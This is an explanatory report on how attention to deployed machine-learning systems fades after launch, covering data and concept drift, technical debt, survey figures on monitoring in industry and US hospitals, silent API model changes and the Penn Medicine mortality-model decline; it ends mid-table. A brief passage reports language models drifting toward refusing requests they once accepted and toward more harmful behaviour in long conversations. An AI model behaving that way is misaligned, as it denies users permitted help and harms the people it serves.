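# How Attention to Deployed AI Systems Fades After Launch

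## What does a deployed AI system need after launch?

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model and the data feeds, software and people that put its outputs to use in practice. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, and many kinds of companies use them to answer customers or carry out tasks on a computer. Nearly all these systems use machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical function, the model, to past examples and apply it to new cases instead of writing the rules by hand.

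Organizations tend to test a model closely before launch and monitor it less closely afterwards. Testing before launch cannot replace monitoring because it mostly takes place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Their paper, published by the US standards agency NIST, counts any type of measurement after launch as monitoring. In a narrower sense, monitoring means measuring a deployed system, continuously or at intervals, to see whether it still works as intended. Oversight combines monitoring with the people and authority needed to interpret the results and act on them.

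### A risk score from launch to its third year

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital launches a model that estimates, before discharge, each patient's chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. Nurses phone everyone whose chance is above 20%. The model was trained on five years of the hospital's records of age, diagnoses, earlier admissions, medicines and blood tests. The data scientist who built it is also its owner, meaning the named person or team answerable for a deployed system.

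In the fifth month, the laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, so a healthy patient's reading of 1 becomes 88. The model accepts any number, so it keeps running, but the call list fills up with people whose kidneys are fine. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether input values are missing or impossible, and whether they still resemble the records the model learned from.

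Someone also has to compare predictions with real outcomes, known as the ground truth. Here the ground truth arrives 30 days late and with gaps, because some patients return to a different hospital. A bank waits longer, often years, and never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The nurses' calls can also change the outcome. If a call keeps a patient with a high score out of the hospital, the score looks wrong even though it helped. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found 15 that raised the problem of late, missing or altered ground truth.

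The hospital sets up alerts, automatic messages sent when a measured value crosses a limit, so that people don't have to keep watching charts. One alert goes out when the share of patients above the 20% line doubles in a week. The cause might be a bad flu season or a broken data feed. Somebody has to receive the message, work out the cause, and have the authority to suspend the call list in the meantime.

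In the second year, the hospital opens a home-care program, and patients now return less often than earlier patients with the same records. The model needs updating on recent cases. The new version then has to pass the pre-launch checks again on current data (revalidation), and somebody has to decide whether 20% is still the right threshold.

Late that year the data scientist takes another job. A successor needs to learn what each input means, why the cutoff is 20%, which alerts matter and who uses the score. Some of this is written down, but a good deal of it probably isn't.

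By the third year the hospital has bought a new records system that includes its own score. Retiring the old score means switching it off, finding everyone who still relies on it, and keeping enough records to answer later questions about past decisions. If nobody does this, the old score becomes an orphaned system, meaning one that still runs after its owner has left, moved to other work or ceased to exist.

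### Why machine learning needs more of this than ordinary software

A learned system can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. Ordinary software needs maintenance too, but a payroll program that computes tax correctly will keep doing so until someone changes the program, its surroundings or the tax law, and changes in the law are announced. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a system's behavior as a function B(c) of its configuration c: the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the inputs, the model's fitted parameters, any prompts, and the computing environment. At launch, the organization checks that B(c) falls within agreed limits. But the cases that arrive at time t come from a distribution P<sub>t</sub> that changes over time, so a configuration that passed at launch can later fall outside those limits even if nobody has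 changed any part of it.

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs x that a model receives, compared with those it learned from. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between the inputs and the correct answer y, and it can happen while the inputs look the same. The new creatinine units cause data drift, even though no patient's health changed. The home-care program causes concept drift, because patients with identical records now return less often. Detecting that change requires ground truth, since checks on inputs alone can't reveal it. Data drift can also occur while predictions stay good. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, whom the model already handles well.

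Both kinds of drift can lead to silent failure, a fault that makes outputs worse while the software keeps running and reports no error. For example, a model may still give every patient a number between 0 and 100%, even though those numbers have become less accurate. Standard software monitoring measures response times, error rates and whether a service is up. Naveed and colleagues explain that a machine learning system can appear normal on all of these measures and return technically valid responses while its accuracy or fairness deteriorates.

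Ordinary programs also fail silently at times, but for a program like payroll, somebody can write down the right answer and test for it. People use machine learning when they cannot write the desired behavior down as rules, so they have no complete specification to test the live system against.

### The hidden technical debt of machine learning

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems are relatively fast and cheap to build and launch, but difficult and expensive to maintain. They used the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of technical debt, which is the future maintenance cost created by choices that made a system quicker to launch. Taking on this debt can be sensible, but somebody has to do the extra maintenance. In machine learning, much of the debt is in the connections between parts,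 so tidying the code does not remove it. A mature system, they wrote, might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue" code that moves data in and out of it.

The first problem they describe is entangled inputs. A model weighs its inputs jointly, so if the distribution of one input shifts, the best weights on all the others may shift too. Adding or removing an input, or altering a training setting, can have the same effect. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". At the hospital, whoever refits the model to handle the creatinine change has to recheck the entire score. The problem is worse when one model corrects another. The heart clinic, for example, might fit a small adjustment on top of the hospital's score because its patients are different. An improvement to the main score can then make the clinic's version worse, and a stack of such corrections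 can reach a point where nobody can improve any one part without harming the whole.

Unstable data dependencies are inputs that come from another team or another model and can change at any time. Even an improvement to an input can do damage. If a laboratory's machine always read slightly high, the model learned to allow for that, and its predictions will be off once the machine is recalibrated without notice. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a bank that renames some fields in its transaction records. Its fraud model misreads them, and false alarms and customer complaints surge. Compilers can list which pieces of code depend on which others, but comparable tools for data were scarce when Sculley and colleagues wrote. One defence is to freeze a copy of the input and change it only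 after testing, but the copy goes stale and somebody has to maintain several versions at once.

Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without the owner's knowledge. Suppose the bed-planning office finds the readmission score in a shared database and starts to forecast occupancy from it. The next refit helps the nurses but makes the forecasts unreliable, and nobody connects the two for weeks. The owner cannot judge whom a change will hurt or safely switch the model off. Restricting access prevents this, because without barriers, engineers working to a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

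A pipeline jungle is a data preparation process that has built up one step at a time, through added extracts, joins, samples and intermediate files. A fault in any step may show up only as slightly odd scores at the end, and testing usually requires an expensive run of the whole pipeline. Handover is also slow, because the successor has to work out why each step exists. Sculley and colleagues suspected that a root cause was keeping researchers and engineers in separate teams.

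Configuration debt builds up in the settings that determine which inputs a system uses, over which dates, and with which substitutes and cut-offs. In a mature system, these settings can take up more lines than the ordinary code, yet engineers often treat them as an afterthought. In one of the paper's examples, an input was logged wrongly for a few days in September. In another, an input is unavailable in live operation and needs a substitute. Each such setting depends on a fact that somebody has to remember at every update. The hospital's 20% threshold is also a setting, and after the model is refitted, the same threshold may select a quite different group of patients.

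### Which later studies confirmed or revised the argument

The 2015 paper contains no measurements. Tukur and colleagues class it as a conceptual essay based on experience at Google, which is not much like a hospital or a small lender. Of the 60 studies from 2015 to 2025 in their own review, 27 discuss data debt, 12 configuration debt, nine pipeline jungles and six undeclared consumers. Only four, including the 2015 paper, discuss entanglement. These counts reflect what researchers write about, which is a poor guide to what happens in practice. Still, *The Evolution of Technical Debt from DevOps to Generative AI*, a separate review of 61 sources by Moreschini, Arvanitou and colleagues, also emphasizes data and pipelines.

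Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Technical debt in AI-enabled systems* by describing nine kinds of debt to 53 practitioners, each of whom judged six. Of the 36 who judged pipeline jungles, 18 had met them at least sometimes, and 12 of those 18 called them very or extremely problematic. Of the 37 who judged undeclared consumers, 29 had met them rarely or never, yet 30 rated them highly severe.

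The low frequency deserves little weight because nearly half of the sample worked in firms with fewer than ten employees, which rarely have another department that could use a model's score. Also, an owner who knows about a consumer would no longer call it undeclared. Respondents rated the severity high mainly because they feared that outsiders with free access could study the system and exploit it, whereas the Google engineers worried about breaking things by accident. Ratings for correction cascades, the stacked models in the heart clinic example, were spread evenly from mild to severe.

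Much of the technical debt in machine learning systems is also found in other software, and the claim that machine learning carries far more debt has held up least well. In *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*, Bogner and colleagues (2021) mapped 21 studies and found infrastructure debt in 12 of them, more than any other established type. Infrastructure debt was a known category long before machine learning.

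Programmers also leave comments in code that admit to a shortcut, and researchers count these. Bhatia and colleagues once found them twice as dense in machine learning projects as elsewhere. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the count on 477 projects. Such comments made up 4.10% of all comments in machine learning projects, about 1.3 times the 3.23% in other software, and 3.95% in projects built on large language models. Even this smaller gap is uncertain, because when they checked 377 flagged comments from language model projects by hand, 166 were false alarms. Comments also record only the debt a programmer noticed, and the 2015 argument was largely about debt that nobody sees in the code.

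In the language model projects they studied, deployment and monitoring accounted for 30% of the admitted debt that belonged to a particular stage of the work, more than any other stage.

### Four ways attention fades

Technical debt makes a deployed system harder to look after, but people also stop looking after systems for other reasons. At the hospital, this could happen in four ways, all while the score kept running normally.

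A deployed system may have no owner. For example, the data scientist responsible for it may have left while the register of systems still lists their name, so messages to them bounce. A nurse who suspects a fault then has no one to tell, and no one has the authority to suspend the system's score.

The hospital may instead appoint a successor but assign all of that person's time to the next launch, so nobody is paid to watch the system. This is harder to spot from outside because the register correctly lists an owner.

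The hospital may also pay for monitoring and have nobody read the results. If a drift report arrives every Monday and forty in a row need no action, the staff may start sending it to a folder unread. This tendency to ignore or silence alerts after many have led to nothing is usually called alert fatigue.

Last, nobody checks whether the monitors still work. A monitor depends on data feeds, just as the model does. Suppose that after a database change, the job that compares predictions with outcomes starts to read an empty table. It finds no discrepancies, so its chart stays flat and green. A team that studies the chart every morning can't tell from it whether the system is healthy or the monitor is broken.

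These failures often make one another worse. When an owner leaves, no one argues for next year's budget, and without a budget the alerts go unread. But the failures need different remedies, and they get unequal attention. Among their 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues count 30 that report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, 15 that report badly set alerts, eight that report the cost of monitoring, including staff, and seven that report technical debt in the monitoring tools themselves. These categories match the four failures only loosely, and the last count may be too low because broken monitors can go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

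If nobody ever monitored a system, the organization has to build oversight from nothing, because it has no baseline from launch, no alert limits and no former owner to ask. Where attention has faded, there is still a dashboard, a name in a register and a channel for alerts, so oversight is easier to restore. But the problem is also easier to miss, because a manager who gets a questionnaire asking whether the hospital monitors its readmission score will tick yes in good faith.

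## How many deployed AI systems does anyone monitor?

Most figures on how many deployed systems anyone monitors come from questionnaires, and much of the disagreement among them comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Practitioners' estimates in a 2022 international survey imply that roughly 42% of deployed machine learning projects are monitored. In a 2025 survey, 77% of practitioners said they monitor. The figures for US hospitals range from 53% to 79%, depending on how one counts.

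### Practitioners' estimates in 2022

Zimelewicz, Alves and colleagues ran an online survey from January to April 2022 for *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*. They sent the link to professionals at partner companies and shared it on social media. They received 188 complete responses from 25 countries, mostly from places where they had industrial contacts, such as Brazil and Turkey. The paper lists no funder. A sample of volunteers can't represent the whole industry, and the results are also dated, since the respondents answered before ChatGPT came out.

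The researchers asked each person to estimate what percentage of the projects that reach production have models that someone monitors. Of the 160 who answered, 33% put it below 20%, and 19% put it at 80% or more. The paper groups the estimates into five bands. If the answers in each band average out at its midpoint, the overall mean is the average of the midpoints, weighted by each band's share of respondents.

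| Estimated share of deployed projects with monitoring | Respondents | Midpoint | Contribution to the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33.1% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 20–40% | 21.1% | 30% | 6.3 |
| 40–60% | 18.6% | 50% | 9.3 |
| 60–80% | 8.0% | 70% | 5.6 |
| 80–100% | 19.1% | 90% | 17.2 |

The contributions add up to a mean of about 42%. Replacing the midpoints with other values from the same bands would change this by at most about 10 percentage points. The mean would be 40% if everyone in the lowest band meant 0% and everyone in the highest meant 100%. It would be 32% if all answers lay at the bottom of their bands and 52% if all lay at the top.

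Counting every respondent equally is a more doubtful assumption. Suppose one person has worked on two deployed projects, both monitored, and another on 20, of which two were monitored. Their estimates are 100% and 10%, which average 55%, but only four of the 22 projects (18%) had monitoring. The calculation also assumes that people remember accurately, know what happened to projects they left, and mean the same thing by monitoring. The 42% is therefore an average of respondents' estimates, and the true share of monitored projects could be well above or below it.

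The paper also reports margins of error that are far too narrow. It gives the 33% figure a 95% confidence interval of 32.8% to 33.3%, whereas a random sample of 160 people would give about 26% to 40%. The researchers drew 1,000 resamples from the answers, and the width of their interval matches the uncertainty in the average of those resamples. Drawing more resamples shrinks that uncertainty, even if no more people answer the survey.

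In the same survey, 71% of 168 respondents said they or their organizations did not follow MLOps, a set of practices for running machine learning systems with automated routines. This is weak evidence about monitoring because the question's example was an automated pipeline for retraining and redeploying models. A team that checks its model by hand every week could reasonably answer no.

### Why the 2025 figure is higher

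For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, most of them in Pakistan, Australia and the United States. They recruited 63 through social media, mainly by direct message on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Funding came partly from a Monash University scholarship and the Australian Research Council.

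The 2025 question was whether respondents monitor production systems at all, and 77% said yes. Someone who has worked on five deployed systems and monitors one of them would answer 20% to the 2022 question and yes to the 2025 question. Both results could therefore be true of the same population. If 77% of practitioners monitor something, and they monitor 54% of their projects on average, the average across all practitioners is 0.77 × 54%, or about 42%.

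Answers to another question in the 2022 survey support this explanation. Zimelewicz and colleagues asked which aspects of deployed models people had seen monitored. Of the 188 respondents, 153 answered, and about nine of them chose "other". So at least 144 people, or 77% of respondents, had worked on a system where someone monitored an aspect on the list, such as inputs, outputs or fairness. The exact match with the 2025 figure is a coincidence, but it means the gap between 42% and 77% is not evidence that monitoring improved between 2022 and 2025.

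The 77% also depends on a generous definition of monitoring. It consists of 47% who use automated monitoring, 19% who monitor manually, 9% who rely on user feedback and 2% who combine these methods. Relying on user feedback can mean waiting for complaints. Excluding that group lowers the figure to 68%, and counting only automated or combined methods lowers it to 49%.

Judging from the published percentages, about three-quarters of the people who monitored reported problems in live systems, compared with roughly half of those who did not monitor. Monitoring may reveal faults that other teams miss, or teams may start to monitor after something goes wrong. The difference may also be partly chance, because the group that did not monitor had only about 20 people.

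Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it takes to find and fix a problem. Sixteen percent said less than a day, 44% said one to two days, and 40% said from three days to more than a week. These figures combine detection with repair, so they don't show how long detection alone takes. They also leave out faults nobody has noticed yet, which probably makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

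### What US hospitals report

The figures for hospitals are better because the American Hospital Association sends an information technology questionnaire to every US hospital each year. The federal health department's technology policy office (ASTP) has funded it. The questionnaire goes to the chief executive, who is asked to pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's health technology. In 2024, 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. Analysts give extra weight to responses from the kinds of hospital that respond less often, but this can't correct for differences they don't measure.

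Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Their university's summary, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), reports that about 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The last two figures are shares of the hospitals that used models, and count only evaluations on a hospital's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The article adds that these local evaluations were more common at hospitals that had built their own models, probably because building and checking a model take similar skills.

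The 61% almost certainly leaves out hospitals that had checked only some of their models for accuracy, so the other 39% cannot be counted as hospitals that never checked any. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), ASTP's own analysis of the same survey, found that 63% of hospitals using predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy in 2023, and another 17% had checked some or a few.

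A local accuracy check may also take place before launch. The association first asked about evaluation or monitoring after launch in 2024. That year, 79% of hospitals with predictive models reported doing this for at least a few of them, including 58% that did so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they monitored none.

Nearly one in five respondents answered "don't know" when asked what share of their hospital's models anyone had checked since launch. The hospitals had chosen these respondents for their knowledge of its technology, and 97% of hospitals could name a person or committee accountable for evaluating models. Some of the hospitals that answered "don't know" may monitor carefully in a department the respondent never deals with, and others may not monitor at all.

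Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that 53% of hospitals that used models monitored most or all of them. Chang and colleagues' figure of 58% seems to be higher mostly because they excluded missing answers and started from 1,587 hospitals, while Everson and colleagues started from 1,752. The numerator is roughly 900 hospitals in both papers. Everson and colleagues also found that 33% of the hospitals did none of the three things (accuracy checks, bias checks and monitoring after launch) for most or all of their models.

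These numbers tend to lose their qualifications as other writers repeat them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an independent analysis of the survey, reports that 58.1% of hospitals conducted evaluation and monitoring after launch, but omits that this meant all or most models. A later review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reports that "only 58.1%" did any such monitoring, though the correct figure for any monitoring is 79%. It adds that most of these hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, which the 2024 survey questions on predictive models did not mention.

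Monitoring rates vary widely by type of hospital. Among members of multi-hospital systems, 62% monitored all or most models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals and 47% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. The share of system members that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024, while the share of independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but independent hospitals don't seem to have shared in the national improvement.

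### Companies running AI agents

The evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, is much thinner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study by Pan and colleagues, surveyed 306 practitioners in 26 fields. Only 111 of them said what stage their agents had reached, and 82% of those had agents in production or in a pilot. Just 35 reported how many people used their agents, and a quarter of those reported from tens of thousands to over a million daily users.

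The study also included 20 detailed case studies. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues found that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. An agent that stops this often gets some oversight in ordinary use, because someone has to look at its work before it continues. But a person who approves one step may never see a slow decline across thousands of tasks. The figures also don't show how many teams still evaluate an agent a year after its launch.

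Hospital surveys may eventually provide better numbers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on monitoring generative tools after launch, but Richwine and colleagues analyzed where the tools came from and what hospitals used them for. The association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) covers monitoring again and adds a question on whether hospitals use agents, but it has no separate question on whether anyone monitors those agents.

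### Monitoring that lapsed and monitoring that never began

These surveys can identify systems without monitoring, but a single survey can't show whether monitoring stopped or never began. Suppose two companies each run ten systems and monitor four. One monitored all ten at launch and later stopped monitoring six, while the other never monitored those six. Both would report monitoring 40% of their systems, although attention faded only at the first company.

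Repeating a survey a year later can miss lapses in monitoring, because organizations keep adding systems. Suppose a company monitors six of its ten systems. Over the next year, it launches 20 more with monitoring in place and stops watching four of the original six. It now monitors 22 of 30 systems, so its share has risen from 60% to 73% even though most of its older monitoring has lapsed. Something similar could be happening in hospitals. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But the share of model-using hospitals that applied the models to billing also rose, from 36% to 61%, so many of the models were probably new.

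The wording of the hospital question makes a lapse in monitoring even harder to see. It covers the share of models that "have been evaluated", and lists evaluation or monitoring after launch as one kind of evaluation. A hospital that checked its readmission score once, a month after launch, could truthfully count that model every year from then on, even if it never checked again.

The hospital survey comes closest to following the same organizations over time. Huang and colleagues had 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so about 1,490 hospitals must have answered in both 2023 and 2024. But the question about monitoring after launch appeared only in 2024. With the 2025 and 2026 questionnaires, researchers will be able to compare a hospital's answers across three years, although they will have to allow for a change in wording, since the newer versions specify monitoring "of accuracy,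 bias or impact". They still won't be able to follow an individual model, because the answers cover a hospital's models as a group.

Huang and colleagues did find one possible sign of fading knowledge. The share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump that large in one year could also come from newly bought tools or from different people filling in the form, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

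The Healthcare Financial Management Association and the research firm Eliciting Insights have repeatedly surveyed finance chiefs at health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 70% had some kind of AI governance process in 2025, up from 41% in 2024. A governance process can be a committee that approves purchases, so the increase doesn't show whether monitoring after launch changed.

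Every survey of this kind is also likely to miss orphaned systems. Practitioners answer for the systems they remember, and a hospital's technology chief answers for the models on the hospital's list. If a model's owner left three years ago and nobody listed it, it probably won't appear in anyone's answer. Attention has faded most for these systems, so the surveys are likely to overstate how much monitoring goes on.

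Researchers would need a dated history of each system to tell whether monitoring lapsed or never began. It would show when the system launched, when someone last completed a check and, ideally, how often anyone opened its dashboard. Internal audits and dashboard access logs could supply this history, but none of these surveys collected it.

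## How do models get worse without anyone noticing?

Even an organization that still monitors a system can miss a decline, because the cause often lies outside the software. A model's error rate is an average over the cases it receives. If P<sub>t</sub>(x) is the share of cases of type x at time t, and r<sub>t</sub>(x) is how often the model gets those cases wrong, the overall error rate is

R<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> P<sub>t</sub>(x) r<sub>t</sub>(x)

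A model's error rate rises if difficult cases become more common, or if the model starts to get cases wrong that it used to get right. Either change can cause a failure that no one notices.

### From a change in the world to a wrong score

Suppose a model that predicts hospital readmissions is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, perhaps because its training records included few older people. If older patients go from 20% to 50% of discharges, the overall error rate rises from 14% to 20%, even though its error rate within each group hasn't changed.

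The average can also hide a real decline. If accuracy falls from 85% to 65% for a tenth of patients and stays at 85% for everyone else, overall accuracy drops only to 83%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians who check a model after launch tend to do so occasionally, by hand, and with averages of this kind.

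People may also change their behavior, so that the same input no longer predicts the same outcome. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit to decide whom to send offers to. Every customer gains an enquiry, and some now have more than two, although they are as likely to repay as before.

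*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new treatment guidelines and replacement laboratory hardware among the changes that can make predictions fail in hospitals. Zhou, Chen and Lipton note in *Evaluating Model Performance* (2023) that a 2008 change of health record system in MIMIC-III, a widely used critical care dataset, coincided with sudden drops in how well models predicted deaths.

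A data feed that stops updating is harder to spot than one that breaks, because old values often stay close to the current ones for a while. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practices, Zinkevich describes a table behind the Google Play app store that had been out of date for six months. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Zinkevich explains that the learning system adjusts to a stale table, and its performance decays gradually. Presumably each retraining puts less weight on the stale input, so performance never drops suddenly and nobody investigates. The average loss over the six months was probably smaller than the 2% Google regained at the end.

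Retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions changed can also make it worse. Suppose 100 heart failure patients each have a 40% chance of returning to the hospital, and a phone call from a nurse cuts that to 15%. The model flags them, the nurses call, and 15 return. The hospital then retrains the model on these records. The new version gives similar patients a score of 15%, which is below the 20% threshold for a call, so the nurses don't call the next 100 such patients, and 40 return. The retrained model would have passed a check against the old outcomes, because only 15% of those patients returned.

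### When a supplier changes the model

A company that builds on a large language model often rents it through an API, which lets the company's software send requests to the supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model, its safety rules or the software that runs it while the company's code stays the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li explain in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that these changes can make the model refuse requests it used to accept, or break a format that another program relies on.

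The best measurements of how often this happens come from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. For more than four months, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one supplier. Each request consisted of the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word). They recorded the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows. They flagged a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

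They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed because anyone can download their parameters. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

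The method is very sensitive, but it can't show whether answers got better or worse. At least one of the changes was probably a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

There is less evidence that a model's behavior has changed while its name stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that the supplier can point to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they found the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Chishti and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write the same database function on two consecutive days. The first day's code passed every test, and the second day's failed one. This could be chance, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, and the same prompt sometimes produced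 code that passed and then code that failed. Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem is better evidence that faults on the supplier's side can degrade answers.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the March and June versions were explicitly different, so a company that stayed on the March version would not have experienced that drop. Chishti and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a decline without any version change.

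### What the population stability index can detect

While a bank waits to learn which borrowers default, it can compare its current customers with the ones it used to build the scorecard. The most common measure for this is the population stability index. The bank sorts cases into bins, such as bands of income or of the score itself. If e is a bin's old share and a is its new share, the index is

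PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

A bin adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount otherwise, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Suppose 50% of a hospital's patients used to fall in the low band of readmission scores, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high band, and the split is now 40/30/30.

| Score band | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
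| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher means a major shift. So this change would not trigger a warning, even though the high band and the nurses' call list have both grown by half.

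du Pisanie and colleagues note that such cutoffs are difficult to justify statistically. Part of the trouble is that the index depends on sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (k − 1)/m, where k is the number of bins and m the number of new cases. With ten bins and 100 patients this is 0.09, which is almost a warning. With a million customers it is 0.000009, so a bank that used a significance test instead of a cutoff would get alarms about shifts far too small to matter.

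A bigger limitation is that the index uses only shares, so it can't detect pure concept drift. Suppose the readmission model places 1,000 patients in the original 50/30/20 bands, and nurses call only the high band. Then a nearby rehabilitation clinic closes. Many medium-band patients used to recover there, but none of the model's inputs record whether the clinic is open.

| Score band | Patients | Returns before closure | Returns after closure |
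|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 120 |
| High | 200 | 120 | 120 |

The shares haven't moved, so the index is zero. But accuracy has fallen from 86.5% to 77.5%, counting each flag as a prediction that the patient will return. The number of patients who return without a call has risen from 55 to 145.

### Penn Medicine's mortality model

Since January 2019, the University of Pennsylvania's health system has used a model to estimate each cancer outpatient's chance of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is above about 10%, the system prompts the clinician to consider a conversation about the patient's wishes for care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020, comparing the period before March 2020 with June to December 2020.

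The share of appointments that the model flagged as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%, or about 7 percentage points. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports this as the model getting "7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die", but the share of appointments flagged doesn't measure how well the model predicts deaths, and the figure understates the problem. Among patients who did die within 180 days, the share that the model had flagged at their first appointment in each period fell from 58.8% to 42.3%, a drop of 16.5 points. When the researchers instead picked a random appointment for each patient, the drop was 11.7 points.

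Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate barely changed between the periods, but remote visits rose from almost none to 26% of appointments, and the share of appointments with no laboratory tests beforehand rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without recent tests and 14.0% for those with them. Some of that gap is probably real, since doctors tend to order fewer tests for healthier people. But a very sick patient who skipped a blood test to stay away from the hospital would also have received a low score. The study covers one institution and can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how advanced the patients' cancers were.

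According to KFF Health News, a routine technical checkup uncovered the decline. The study appeared in March 2022, more than a year after the scores had begun to recover, though someone at Penn may have noticed the decline well before then. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one, and that some of those conversations might have prevented unnecessary chemotherapy. The study counted missed flags, but doctors can start the conversation without a flag, so it's unclear how many patients missed out on one.

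The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual rates. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Both can show little change while a system that depends on a cutoff gets much worse. If every score falls by two points, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but everyone who was between 10% and 12% falls below a 10% cutoff and loses their flag. At Penn, the average score fell from 13.2% to 11.0%.

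Models that predicted deaths after surgery at another hospital had a similar problem. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that the trade-off between identifying patients who would die and raising false alarms became drastically worse during the pandemic, while AUROC was almost unaffected for at least one type of model. A team tracking only AUROC would have seen little sign of the decline.

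### Newer studies of live clinical systems

The pandemic was an unusual shock, so it matters whether models also decline in ordinary operation. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives AUROC and the calibration slope before launch, in the first six months and after that. A slope below 1 means the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

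| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
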